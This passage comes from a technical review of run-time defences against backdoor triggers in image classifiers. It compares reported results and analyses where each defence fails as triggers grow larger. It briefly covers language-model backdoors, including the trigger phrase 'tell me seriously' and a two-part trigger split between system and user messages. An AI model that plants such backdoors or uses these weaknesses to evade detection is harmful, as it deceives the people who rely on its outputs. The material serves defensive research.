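2. It compares the result with the original input. The diffusion model should restore clean regions almost exactly and a visible trigger badly, so a large difference marks a likely trigger. SampDetox adds stronger noise there, with the amount set pixel by pixel, and runs the diffusion model again.

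By default, it uses 20 steps of noise in the first stage and 120 in the second. The second stage does locate the trigger, but by comparing images rather than querying the classifier.

*BDFirewall* criticises the link between visibility and robustness. A small solid patch completely replaces the pixels it covers and resists noise, but it barely changes the whole picture's similarity score. A 3×3 patch on a 32×32 picture might lower the score in a 7×7 area around it. Even if the score there dropped to 0 and stayed at 1 everywhere else, the whole picture's SSIM would be 0.95 and v about 0.02, far below 0.13. SampDetox's scheme would therefore treat the patch as a faint trigger that weak noise can destroy.

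An experiment in *BDFirewall* shows that weak noise doesn't destroy a small patch trigger. With 20 steps of noise and restoration, much like SampDetox's first stage, the attack success rate of a warping trigger fell from 89.7% to 1.4%, but that of a 3×3 patch stayed at 95.0%.

This does not fully explain why SampDetox misses patches, because its second stage compares the input with the restored copy region by region, and a small patch could still stand out there. Miah and Bi (2026) suggest in *Lite-BD* that a diffusion model may rebuild the patch. In that case the restored copy would match the input, and the patch would get no extra noise.

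In the *BDFirewall* tests on CIFAR-10, SampDetox's recovered accuracy was 83.9% for the warp trigger, 71.9% for the patch trigger and 3.1% for faint stripes across the whole picture. Because the stripes are everywhere, they are a problem for any method that relies on local differences.

### A separate stage for each kind of trigger

BDFirewall has one stage for each of its three classes of trigger: high visibility (patches), semi visibility (patterns mixed into the picture) and low visibility (such as warps). Every picture goes through all three stages.

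BDFirewall's first stage masks and refills anything that looks like a patch, as the previous section described. The second deals with overlays and stripes. Its network treats the clean content as noise and tries to recover the trigger, the reverse of usual noise removal, and BDFirewall then subtracts the recovered trigger from the picture. The developers chose this approach because triggers vary without limit, while clean content is fairly consistent. They trained the network on clean pictures with random patterns blended in at an opacity between 0.1 and 0.4. For a picture with no pattern, it should output zero. The third stage adds weak noise in 20 steps and removes it with a diffusion model.

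The developers switched the stages on and off to see what each contributes. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | No defence | Patch stage only | Overlay stage only | Noise stage only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch | 95.0% | 0.9% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 2.4% |
| Blended overlay | 99.9% | 99.4% | 26.1% | 53.1% | 4.0% |
| Warp | 89.7% | 89.7% | 59.7% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

No single stage handles all three triggers, and the patch stops working only when something locates and covers it. But running every stage on every picture lowered recovered accuracy for the patch, from 90.7% with the first stage alone to 84.7% with all three.

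The order of the stages also matters. Running the noise stage first, then the patch stage and then the overlay stage, raised the patch's attack success rate from 2.4% to 25.0%.

*BDFirewall* reports an average ASR 33.25 points lower and a recovered accuracy 29.64 points higher than ZIP and SampDetox, the leading black-box defences it was compared with. The averages cover three datasets, with 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the others. Most of the gain was on patch and overlay attacks. Against the warping attack on CIFAR-10, SampDetox had a slightly lower ASR, at 2.5% compared with 2.8% for BDFirewall.

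*BDFirewall* also reports a speed-up of up to 111 times for batches of 128 pictures. For a single picture, its method took 0.12 seconds, against 0.40 for SampDetox and 7.49 for ZIP, so it was about three times as fast as SampDetox. SampDetox took 118.77 seconds for a batch of 64, or 1.9 seconds per picture, nearly five times as long as for a picture on its own. Batching normally reduces the time per picture, so part of the large speed-up may reflect how SampDetox's code handles batches.

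Most of BDFirewall's remaining time goes to the diffusion steps. Cutting them from 20 to 5 reduced the time for a batch of 64 from 0.65 to 0.29 seconds, but recovered accuracy fell by 3 points for the patch, 8 for the warp and 13 for the overlay. With a single step, recovered accuracy fell to 44% for the patch and 19% for the overlay.

BDFirewall depends on clean training pictures that resemble the ones it will process. For the main CIFAR-10 results, its networks learned from CIFAR-10. Training them instead on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in 100 other classes, lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points on average and recovered accuracy by 4.9, but raised the ASR by only 1.1 points.

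Purification fails when the trigger is part of the object. In one attack, the model gives the attacker's label to any green car. The image contains no foreign pattern to remove, and a purifier that repainted the car would change a real feature of the picture. None of the methods in this section clearly defends against that attack.

### Faster and better-informed restoration

Miah and Bi looked for a way to restore detail with less computation. They tested ten transformations, each paired with a step that roughly reverses it, on 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures and their triggered versions under five attacks. Halving the picture's size and then enlarging it reduced the ASR most, followed by blurring and then sharpening. Sun and colleagues had found that downscaling could not reduce the ASR of a 2×2 coloured patch on CIFAR-10, so the ranking may depend on the trigger and on how far the picture shrinks.

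The Lite-BD defence shrinks the picture by a random factor, then enlarges it with a super-resolution network. This network adds plausible detail to a low-resolution picture in one pass, whereas a diffusion model needs many. Lite-BD then queries the classifier with the enlarged picture. If the label has changed, Lite-BD treats this as a sign that it has removed a trigger and keeps the new label.

If the label has not changed, Lite-BD runs a second stage. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading at low frequencies to fine detail at high ones. Lite-BD divides these frequencies into bands, removes one band at a time and queries the model on each result. If removing a band changes the label, it uses that version of the picture. If several bands do, it chooses the version missing the highest one, since losing fine detail does the least harm. If none do, it treats the picture as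 clean and uses the original.

Returning the original protects clean pictures whose labels are stable. But Lite-BD treats any label change as a sign of a trigger, so it has the same ambiguity as the covering methods. If shrinking makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, Lite-BD keeps the wrong label. Each extra frequency band adds another chance of misclassifying a clean picture.

The table shows Miah and Bi's averages over ten attacks. They tested two super-resolution networks, and the Lite-BD figures come from the one that did better on CIFAR-10.

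| Pictures | Defence | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lite-BD | 88.2% | 82.1% | 7.2% |
| | ZIP | 87.9% | 51.2% | 40.4% |
| | SampDetox | 77.9% | 49.8% | 29.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Lite-BD | 73.4% | 64.2% | 11.3% |
| | ZIP | 86.7% | 56.8% | 36.9% |
| | SampDetox | 84.3% | 71.3% | 23.3% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | Lite-BD | 82.6% | 68.0% | 20.0% |
| | ZIP | 92.9% | 70.3% | 38.0% |
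| | SampDetox | 87.5% | 78.3% | 24.2% |

Lite-BD is clearly the best on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets it has the lowest ASR of the three defences but damages more clean pictures, and SampDetox recovers more true labels. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing, so a super-resolution network suited to natural photographs may add the wrong detail. Faint stripes still had an ASR of 35.6% on CIFAR-10, although the frequency stage should suit them because they are concentrated in a narrow frequency band.

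Lite-BD's advantage in speed is large. It took 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture on average, against 1.70 for ZIP and 6.17 for SampDetox.

SemPurify, the defence by Yu and colleagues, gives the image generator more information about what the picture shows. A public tagging model describes the input as a list of words and as a set of numbers that capture finer visual features. SemPurify then blurs the input, and a text-to-image model restores it, guided by the blurred picture and both descriptions. The tagging model doesn't contain the backdoor, so the trigger shouldn't mislead it. In one example, a patch made the classifier label a church "dog", but the tags for the patched picture included "church", "tower" and "sky", and none related to dogs.

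The numerical description helps more than the words. For a patch on Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, recovered accuracy was 69.2% with the words alone, 83.4% with the numbers alone and 83.2% with both. Adding the words to the numbers did help against a faint cartoon overlay, raising recovered accuracy from 72.6% to 77.7%.

With SemPurify, the attack success rate averaged over five attacks was 1.2% to 3.2%, and the average recovered accuracy was 82.6% to 85.8%, depending on the dataset (CIFAR-10, GTSRB or Imagenette). Clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10, 7.3 on GTSRB and 2.4 on Imagenette. SemPurify rebuilds the whole picture, which is still a disadvantage when the trigger is a small patch. On GTSRB, it restored the correct label to 92.8% of patched signs, compared with 97.7% for BDMAE.

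SemPurify took 0.51 seconds per 256×256 image on a data-centre graphics card, half as long as ZIP but more than twice as long as BDMAE, which took 0.21 seconds. It also needed 5.8 GB of graphics memory, nearly four times as much as ZIP.

### Comparing the methods

The next table compares these methods on the criteria a defender is most likely to use when choosing between them. Where several groups tested a method, the table gives the range of their results. The times come from different hardware and image sizes.

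| Defence | Clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 | Seconds per picture | Extra queries | Clean pictures for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink-and-pad | 3 to 24 points | 0.005 | 0 | Not needed |
| ZIP | 5 to 15 points | 1.0 to 7.5 | 0 | Not needed |
| SampDetox | 6 to 15 points | 0.4 to 12.2 | 0 | Needed if no suitable diffusion model exists |
| BDFirewall | 4 points | 0.12 | 0 | Needed |
| Lite-BD | 5 points | 0.05 | 1, plus 1 per frequency band if the label holds | Not needed |
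| SemPurify | 3 points | 0.51 | 0 | Not needed |

The three newest defences seem to do best, but their figures come from their own developers. Most of the figures for the older ones come from developers of competing methods, who have little reason to spend time finding the best settings for a rival. The same defence can look very different depending on who tested it, as the clean accuracy figures show:

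| Pictures | Defence | Sun and colleagues | *BDFirewall* | Miah and Bi | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 93.3% | 92.0% | 93.3% | 89.4% |
| | Shrink-and-pad | 90.7% (weak) | – | 69.6% | 65.3% |
| | ZIP | – | 77.2% | 87.9% | 75.7% |
| | SampDetox | – | 85.9% | 77.9% | 78.1% |
| GTSRB | None | 98.5% | – | 93.3% | 98.1% |
| | Shrink-and-pad | 97.5% (weak) | – | 8.2% | 51.4% |
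| | ZIP | – | – | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| | SampDetox | – | – | 87.5% | 51.9% |

Depending on the study, shrink-and-pad on traffic signs is either nearly harmless or makes the classifier useless. The networks probably differed in how well they tolerate shrunken pictures, and the groups may have shrunk them by different amounts. SampDetox's results depend on its diffusion model. BDFirewall trained new diffusion models for datasets that the published one did not cover. Yu and colleagues ran every method without clean pictures for the task, which may be why SampDetox lost nearly half of its accuracy on signs.

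The groups' security results also differ. On CIFAR-10 pictures with a warp trigger, ZIP's ASR was 5.4% in Miah and Bi's tests, 9.1% in Yu and colleagues' and 32.2% in *BDFirewall*. The results differ even more for solid patches, partly because the groups used patches of different sizes. Yu and colleagues left BDFirewall out of their comparison because it needs clean data, and Miah and Bi compared Lite-BD only with shrink-and-pad, ZIP and SampDetox, so there is no direct test of the three newest defences against one another.

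## Why would a large trigger be harder to remove?

Sun and colleagues tested BDMAE with small patches and icons that cover less than 1% of the picture. An attacker could instead put a poster over a third of a stop sign. Several defences would struggle with a trigger that large because of how they work, although it would also give some of them more information to use.

### The smallest change that forces a label

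*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents a defence based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. The defence works before deployment and needs the model's weights, but the paper states an assumption about trigger size that several run-time defences share.

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that class to almost any picture. It adjusts a mask m and a pattern t to minimise

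error + λ·|m|

The error is large when the model does not give the chosen class to clean pictures with the patch added. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which for a solid patch is the number of pixels it replaces, and λ sets the weight given to size. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the pictures.

Suppose a 4×4 sticker makes the model classify every sign as "speed limit". The smallest patch that does this can't be larger than about 16 pixels, because the sticker is itself such a patch. In the same way, for a trigger of any size that works on nearly every picture, the smallest patch for the target class is no larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues also assume that the trigger is much smaller than the patch any other class would need, and a large trigger breaks this assumption.

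Neural Cleanse looks for an outlier class by measuring how far each class's patch size is from the median. In a hypothetical classifier with seven classes, six need patches of 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130 pixels, and the search finds a 15-pixel patch for the seventh, which is the attacker's. The median size is 100 pixels, and the median distance from it is 20. Neural Cleanse divides each class's distance by 1.4826 times the median distance, or 29.7, and flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and the result is above 2. The attacker's class scores 85/29.7 = 2.9. If the attacker enlarges the trigger until the smallest working patch has 60 pixels, the score falls to 40/29.7 = 1.3, and Neural Cleanse classifies the model as clean.

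Wang and colleagues found this limit on real models. On the GTSRB traffic signs, the attacker's class stopped standing out when the trigger, a white square, grew beyond 14×14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the picture for handwritten digits and 39% for a face-recognition model. They explain the differences by the number of classes, since a model with more classes needs a larger patch to force pictures into a clean class. The face model's 1,283 classes fit this explanation, but the traffic signs have 43 classes and the digits have 10, and their limits are almost the same.

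The smallest working patch can also be much smaller than the trigger the attacker planted. Two other face-recognition models had triggers that covered 7% of the picture and were designed to excite particular neurons. Neural Cleanse found patches about 11 and 6 times smaller, in other parts of the picture, that set off the same backdoors. Their small size made the backdoors easy to detect, but the patches didn't always help to remove them. For one of the models, Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that the recovered patch excited most. The recovered patch then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the model to ignore the recovered patch cut the original trigger's success to 3.7%.

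Later methods of recovering triggers kept the limit on size. *UNICORN* (2023), which can also recover triggers that are not patches, caps the size of the mask and by default confines the search to 10% of the network's internal representation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran contests in detecting backdoored models. It reports that recovering the trigger worked acceptably in more than half of the contest rounds, but counts as a weakness the assumption that the trigger is "consistent and small (in the feature space)".

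"Feature space" means the network's internal representation, so a trigger can be small in feature space and still cover many pixels. A large poster might activate the same few neurons as a small sticker. That would explain why Neural Cleanse found such small substitute triggers in the two face models.

### Limits on how much a defence may remove

A run-time defence without access to the model's weights can't run this search, but NEO, BDMAE and TRIM all have area limits that reflect a similar assumption about trigger size.

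Udeshi and colleagues define the triggers that NEO handles by the smallest square that encloses them, and they estimate the search time by assuming that this square covers at most 10% of the picture. A thin trigger can exceed that limit while covering very little of the picture. A line one pixel wide and 12 pixels long covers 1.2% of a 32×32 picture, but the square around it covers 14%.

A large trigger can also give NEO's block the wrong colour, because its colour is the average of the largest colour group in the picture. If the trigger is a yellow poster covering 40% of a photograph, with a red sign covering 35% and grey sky 25%, the block will be yellow too, and the trigger may still work.

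BDMAE can replace at most a quarter of the picture, or 49 of its 196 grid squares, because it raises its thresholds when more than 49 squares look suspicious. A poster that fills 8×8 squares, a third of the picture, would therefore keep at least 15 of its 64 squares even if BDMAE located it perfectly. Sun and colleagues justify the cap by saying that a trigger should not dominate the image. The cap also protects clean pictures. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, turning off the threshold adjustment lowered clean accuracy from 69.5% to 63.2% with the larger autoencoder.

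TRIM skips any region larger than 25% of the picture, because such a region is probably the main object or the background. A poster with a single outline above that size would never undergo a test. *Beyond Small Patches* reports how the choice of limit affects the result:

| Largest region TRIM may test | Regions per picture, CIFAR-10 | Clean pictures with visible damage, CIFAR-10 | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, ImageNet (10 classes) |
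|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the picture | 2.8 | 2.3% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 3.7 | 2.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 4.2 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.8 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| 70% | 5.2 | 4.2% | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 6.4 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 10.6% |

The limit in the first column is a setting of the defence, so the table doesn't show what happens as the trigger grows. The CIFAR-10 patches whose sizes the paper gives cover at most 4.8% of the picture, so a 10% limit should not exclude them. If the sweep used those patches, the higher ASR at 10% suggests that the outline around a trigger sometimes includes some of its surroundings, which makes the region larger than the trigger.

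At the upper end of the size limit, more attacks succeed even though TRIM is allowed to remove more. *Beyond Small Patches* warns that a loose limit may alter the picture's real content. ASR may rise because TRIM removes the object along with the trigger, and the classifier then sometimes picks the attacker's class by chance. With no limit, TRIM tests about one more region per picture than with a 90% limit. That region must cover more than 90% of the picture, so filling it replaces nearly everything.

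### What random masking leaves behind

BDMAE finds triggers partly by hiding three-quarters of the picture at random and checking whether the model's answer changes. This works if the mask hides enough of the trigger, which is less likely when the trigger is large.

Take a CIFAR-10 picture with a patch in one corner. BDMAE enlarges the picture from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels, so every original pixel becomes a 7×7 block. Each square of the 14×14 grid is 16 pixels wide. A 3×3 patch is 21 pixels wide after enlargement, so it extends into a second row and a second column of the grid and touches four squares. A mask hides 147 of the 196 squares, so the chance that it hides all four is

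147/196 × 146/195 × 145/194 × 144/193 = 31%

The table gives the same calculation for three patch sizes. It also gives the chances of hiding at least half, and at least one, of the squares the patch touches.

| Patch | Width after enlargement | Grid squares touched | All hidden | At least half hidden | At least one hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 7 pixels | 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3×3 | 21 pixels | 4 | 31% | 95% | 99.6% |
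| 7×7 | 49 pixels | 16 | 1% | over 99% | nearly 100% |

If any visible part of the trigger still produces the attacker's answer, a mask changes the answer only when it hides the whole trigger (the "all hidden" column). About 19 of BDMAE's 25 masks would do so for the 1×1 patch, and about 8 for the 3×3 patch. For the 7×7 patch, there is an 82% chance that none would. In that case, the label score would be 0 for every square, and BDMAE would have to rely on the image score alone.

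The later refinement steps would not help much. In each one, BDMAE hides half of the suspicious squares. If the trigger fills more than half of those squares, some of it always stays visible, so the model's answer never changes. BDMAE then lowers the scores of the squares it has just hidden, including those that contain the trigger.

Sun and colleagues found that a version of BDMAE that used only the label score did worse on larger triggers. They attributed this to random masking not removing the whole trigger.

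The 1% figure depends on a one-pixel overlap, however. The 7×7 patch is 49 pixels wide after enlargement and three grid squares are 48 pixels wide, so the patch extends one pixel into a fourth row and column. If that strip is too thin to set off the backdoor, a mask needs to hide only nine squares. Each mask has a 7% chance of hiding all nine, and the chance that at least one of the 25 masks does so is 84%.

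### When a remnant is not enough

Whether a larger trigger is harder to remove by masking depends on how much of it the backdoor needs. If the backdoor needs at least half of the trigger, a random mask will almost always disable a 7×7 patch but will miss a single pixel a quarter of the time. If it needs every part, even a 3×3 patch survives only about one mask in 250.

*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which partial triggers were quite effective on image classifiers. Its own experiments on language models gave the opposite result. The full trigger, "tell me seriously", had an attack success rate of 99.23%, but the word "seriously" alone reached only 20.94%. Keeping more words of a longer trigger could raise the success rate again.

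Image triggers can also fail when they change. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) describes tests that either moved a trigger or changed the brightness of its pixels, and the attack was sensitive to both. Covering half of a patch is a different change, but it may also stop the trigger from matching the pattern the network learned.

*Beyond Small Patches* argues that when a trigger consists of scattered pieces, removing some of them can weaken the trigger enough to change the model's answer. TRIM relies on this for such triggers because it removes one region at a time. It also relies on this for a large poster with a detailed design, which it may divide into several regions. If each remaining part can set off the backdoor, TRIM will miss them all, just as it can miss two separate stickers.

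An attacker can also train the model to need the whole trigger. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on language models with two triggers, one in the operator's standing instructions and the other in the user's message. The training includes counterexamples so that neither trigger works alone, which means a defender can stop the attack by hiding either one. This training makes a backdoor harder to set off by accident but easier to disable.

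### Removing more of the picture

Even if a defence can remove a large trigger, too little of the picture may be left to recognise. Suppose the trigger is a poster covering the middle of a speed-limit sign. Inpainting can produce a plausible digit there, but the rest of the picture may not show whether it should be a 3 or an 8. Removing the trigger then lowers the attack success rate (ASR), but recovered accuracy stays low.

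The defence usually removes more than the trigger. The 7×7 patch in the corner covers 4.8% of the picture, but the 16 grid squares it touches cover 8.2%. For the 3×3 patch, the figures are 0.9% and 2.0%.

Covering a larger area also makes a changed label weaker evidence of a trigger, because hiding 30% of a clean picture will often change its label, while hiding 2% seldom will.

A larger block also weakens NEO's confirmation step, which pastes the covered pixels onto clean pictures. Udeshi and colleagues set the threshold for this step well above R, the share of labels that change when the pasted pixels are harmless, and below 1 − R. If R is 10%, the threshold can be anywhere between 10% and 90%, preferably well above 10%. If larger blocks raise R to 40%, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%, and at 50% no threshold meets the rule. A defender who enlarges the block to catch larger triggers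 will therefore find it harder to tell a trigger from part of a real sign.

Methods that process the whole picture have a similar problem. A 3×3 blur can't change a pixel that has the same colour as its eight neighbours. In a plain white 7×7 square, 25 of the 49 pixels are like this, compared with one of nine in a 3×3 square. To dim the centre of the 7×7 square, a blur has to average over at least 9×9 pixels, more than a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, which would also badly smear the object. Sun and colleagues likewise say that removing large triggers made of curves takes a strong transformation that also damages clean pictures.

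### Why a large trigger can be easier

A larger trigger makes some of the same defences work better. BDMAE's image score compares the input with a version rebuilt from restored squares, using windows with an effective width of about five pixels. A single altered pixel makes up a small part of a window, while a 7×7 patch fills it. Sun and colleagues found that the image score alone worked poorly on a single-pixel trigger. They describe it as favouring large and complex triggers, while the label score favours small ones. BDMAE averages the two scores partly for this reason.

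The image score depends on the autoencoder not redrawing the trigger. A mask leaves about a quarter of a large patch's squares visible on average, and the autoencoder might continue their pattern into the hidden squares as if it were part of the scene. The restored picture would then look more like the input, and the score would fall. This is more likely for a plain white square than for a detailed logo.

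Large patches should also be easier to outline. The segmentation model TRIM uses starts from regularly spaced points in the picture and outlines whatever lies under each one. A trigger that falls between the points may not get its own outline, and TRIM discards very small outlines anyway. A patch that covers 10% of the picture is likely to contain several points and have clear edges, and it is still below the 25% limit. Medium-sized triggers should therefore be the easiest for TRIM to remove, because they are large enough to get their own outline but not so large that TRIM treats them as the main object.

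Removing a large trigger also replaces less extra area relative to the trigger's size. The grid squares that BDMAE has to replace have about five times the area of a single-pixel trigger, but only 1.7 times the area of a 7×7 one.

People notice large triggers more easily. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker will keep the trigger small to avoid detection, and they give the same reason for not worrying too much about the triggers their method misses. But the greater visibility helps only if someone looks at the inputs, and Wang and colleagues accept that an attacker may find ways to enlarge a trigger without making it more obvious.

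## What happens to the defences when the trigger grows?

Some defences work worse against larger triggers and others work better, while the effect on shrink-and-pad depends on the patch's colour. On CIFAR-10, enlarging a patch from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels let many more attacks past ZIP but fewer past TRIM. BDMAE worked about equally well against one-pixel and nine-pixel patches. STRIP's developers call it insensitive to trigger size, but a later benchmark found it less effective against larger triggers.

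All these patches are small. Even the 7×7 patch covers only 4.8% of its picture, far less than a poster covering a third of a stop sign.

### From 3×3 to 7×7 pixels

*Beyond Small Patches* compares TRIM with three other defences at both trigger sizes. The CIFAR-10 tests used five attacks at the smaller size and three at the larger, so the published averages for the two sizes cover different attacks. The averages below cover only the three attacks used at both sizes: a plain patch, a patch that simulates a physical sticker, and a clean-label patch.

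| Defence | ASR, 3×3 | ASR, 7×7 | Clean accuracy, 3×3 | Clean accuracy, 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 97.0% | 92.3% | 83.4% |
| Shrink-and-pad | 8.9% | 13.1% | 80.5% | 76.4% |
| ZIP | 39.1% | 63.9% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| FLARE | 13.8% | 7.1% | 70.9% | 45.7% |
| TRIM | 3.1% | 1.1% | 84.8% | 85.5% |

The averages hide large differences between the attacks, especially for ZIP. These are the separate ASRs, from the smaller patch to the larger:

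| Attack | Shrink-and-pad | ZIP | FLARE | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 7.4% → 9.4% | 5.6% → 39.1% | 12.1% → 8.1% | 3.3% → 0.6% |
| Simulated sticker | 10.1% → 12.1% | 23.7% → 71.1% | 17.9% → 4.9% | 4.7% → 1.8% |
| Clean-label patch | 9.1% → 17.7% | 88.2% → 81.6% | 11.3% → 8.2% | 1.2% → 0.9% |

Enlarging the trigger made ZIP much worse against the plain patch and the simulated sticker. Against the clean-label patch, ZIP had already failed at the smaller size, so the ASR had little room to rise, and it fell slightly. The two steep rises make sense because ZIP starts by blurring the picture, and a larger patch survives the same blur better. But the developers of BDFirewall measured an ASR of 81.1% after ZIP against a 3×3 patch on the same dataset, while *Beyond Small Patches* reports 5.6%. That difference is more than twice the effect of enlarging the patch.

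Shrink-and-pad got worse in all three cases, but by only two points in two of them. The paper doesn't report how much the rival defences' results varied between repeated runs, so a change that small may be due to chance.

FLARE's lower ASR does not show that it handles large triggers better, because it misclassified more than half of the clean pictures in the 7×7 tests. On CIFAR-10, a defence that scrambled every picture until the answers were random would have an ASR of about 10%. FLARE's developers also published it as a way to purify training datasets, so it is odd to compare it with defences that work on one input at a time.

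The clean-accuracy figures are of little use for judging the effect of trigger size. Clean pictures carry no trigger, so its size can affect clean accuracy only through the network, which the researchers had to retrain for each size. Before any defence was applied, the networks with the larger trigger were on average nine points less accurate on clean pictures. TRIM's clean accuracy was nearly eight points below that of the undefended networks at 3×3 and two points above it at 7×7. The gain at 7×7 is strange, because TRIM can only remove parts of a picture.

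Some of the numbers also look like copying errors. With the plain patch, shrink-and-pad has the same clean accuracy, 70.37%, at both sizes, although the undefended networks scored 91.29% and 82.31%. The 82.31% figure is also FLARE's clean accuracy at the smaller size.

TRIM's improvement is probably real for the plain patch and the simulated sticker. Both ASRs fell by nearly three points, and their standard deviations over five runs at the smaller size were only 0.4 and 0.5 points, respectively. The change for the clean-label patch is within the spread. TRIM's design also gives reason to expect an improvement for patches this far below its 25% limit.

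Results on photographs don't show clearly whether a larger trigger weakens or strengthens the defence. In the main ImageNet test, with ten classes, the trigger was a 3×3 patch on a 256×256 picture (0.01% of the area), and TRIM cut the ASR of the simulated sticker to 5.2%. A separate test of TRIM's settings used a 24×24 sticker (0.9% of the area), and the ASR ranged from 3.6% to 18.1% depending on the settings.

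### From one pixel to nine

Sun and colleagues tested BDMAE on CIFAR-10 with checkerboard triggers of different sizes. The full method worked at every size tested. Using only the label score worked less well as the patch grew, and using only the image score failed on a single-pixel trigger.

They also tested coloured and white patches, averaging 14 runs for each with different target classes or starting weights. These are the results for the smallest and largest coloured patches:

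| Version of BDMAE | ASR, 1×1 | ASR, 3×3 | Recovered accuracy, 1×1 | Recovered accuracy, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image score only | 20.0% | 2.9% | 73.4% | 90.1% |
| Label score only | 0.5% | 1.7% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Both scores | 0.6% | 0.5% | 90.7% | 92.1% |

The image score improves greatly as the trigger grows, while the label score has weakened only slightly at 3×3. Combining them works well at both ends of this range. But the range is narrow and excludes triggers so large that random masking should almost never hide the whole patch.

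The same experiments included shrink-and-pad, and here the colour of the patch reversed the effect of its size. These are the ASRs after the weak and the strong version of the defence:

| Patch | Weak, 1×1 → 3×3 | Strong, 1×1 → 3×3 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 42.6% → 3.1% | 87.5% → 3.2% |
| Coloured | 51.3% → 70.1% | 64.5% → 88.3% |

Larger triggers were easier to defeat when the patches were white, but harder when they were coloured. Shrink-and-pad treats all colours alike, so the difference probably comes from what each network learned about its trigger. Colour also mattered on the GTSRB traffic signs, where the strong version left an ASR of 18.6% for white 3×3 patches and 89.0% for coloured ones.

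The small rise for shrink-and-pad in *Beyond Small Patches* is hard to interpret because the paper used only one pattern for its plain patch at each size, and a different pattern might have reversed the result.

On photographs, shrink-and-pad did get steadily worse as the trigger grew. With 100 ImageNet classes, the strong version left an ASR of 2.3% for a single coloured pixel, 3.5% for a 2×2 patch and 7.1% for a 3×3 patch. For three different 15×15 icons, the ASR was 22.8%, 31.2% and 68.0%. The icons differ from the patches in pattern as well as size, and the 45-point gap between icons of the same size shows how much the pattern matters.

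BDMAE worked better against larger triggers on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. A single coloured pixel had an ASR of only 49.6% before any defence, yet BDMAE with its larger autoencoder still let 10.9% of attacks through. Two of the icons had an ASR of at least 99.1% without a defence, and BDMAE cut it to 1.4% and 1.0%. Recovered accuracy was 76.2% for the pixel and about 85% for the icons. One pixel is hard to find in a photograph of 50,176 pixels, whereas a 15×15 icon is easier to find and covers only 0.4% of the picture, so it can still be removed without much damage.

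### The dispute over STRIP

The idea that large triggers defeat defences dates back to at least 2019. That year, the STRIP paper presented the method's insensitivity to trigger size as a particular advantage over Neural Cleanse and SentiNet, another early defence. It described both as having trouble with large triggers such as the Hello Kitty overlay.

The main tests in *STRIP* used a few triggers of very different sizes. At a false rejection rate of 1%, the only misses were handwritten digits with a nine-pixel square, which covers 1.15% of the picture. The defence caught every digit with a heart pattern stretched over the whole picture, and every CIFAR-10 picture with either a small or a large trigger.

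The developers then blended the Hello Kitty cartoon over the whole of each CIFAR-10 picture at an opacity of 0.3. The attack succeeded 99.98% of the time, and STRIP separated the clean and triggered pictures perfectly, but by a much thinner margin than for the small trigger. STRIP flags inputs with low entropy, so the margin is the gap between the highest entropy among the triggered pictures and the lowest among the clean ones.

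| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Lowest entropy of a clean picture | Highest entropy of a triggered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.029 | 0.000000008 |
| Large | 0.092 | 0.005 |
| Hello Kitty overlay, whole picture | 0.0035 | 0.0024 |

The clean value is more than three million times the triggered value for the small trigger, 18 times for the large trigger, and only about 1.5 times for the overlay. Each row comes from a different network, and extreme values depend on one or two unusual pictures. Still, the results show that STRIP worked against large triggers, though not that trigger size made no difference.

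A defender couldn't set a threshold in the narrow gap in the last row without seeing triggered pictures, but could set one that rejects the lowest 1% of clean pictures. That threshold would be above 0.0035, so it would catch all the overlays, though it would also raise some false alarms.

The 2020 benchmark that showed how well single-pixel triggers can work reached a different conclusion. It compared STRIP and NEO on 3×3 and 6×6 patches (0.9% and 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture), each at two levels of opacity, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%. STRIP was less sensitive to patch size than NEO, but NEO caught more of the larger patches at each opacity level.

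STRIP already did badly at the smaller trigger size. It caught 7% of inputs with the plain solid 3×3 patch, while flagging inputs at random would have caught 5%. Its detection rate was 7% to 34% for six of the eight attacks and above 90% for the other two.

Blending probably explains this better than trigger size does. The benchmark's version of STRIP mixed each input equally with a clean picture, which reduced a solid trigger's opacity to 0.5. Most attacks in the benchmark stopped working well below an opacity of 0.4. STRIP caught only the two attacks that hardly depended on opacity, because their triggers still controlled the answer after blending. The triggers in the STRIP paper were just as robust, with a high attack success rate even at an opacity of 0.1.

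On this explanation, STRIP catches triggers that survive blending, whatever their area. It doesn't explain why the 6×6 patches were harder to catch than the 3×3 ones. The benchmark's only explanation is that STRIP's entropy score does not depend on trigger size, which would account for detection staying the same but not for it declining.

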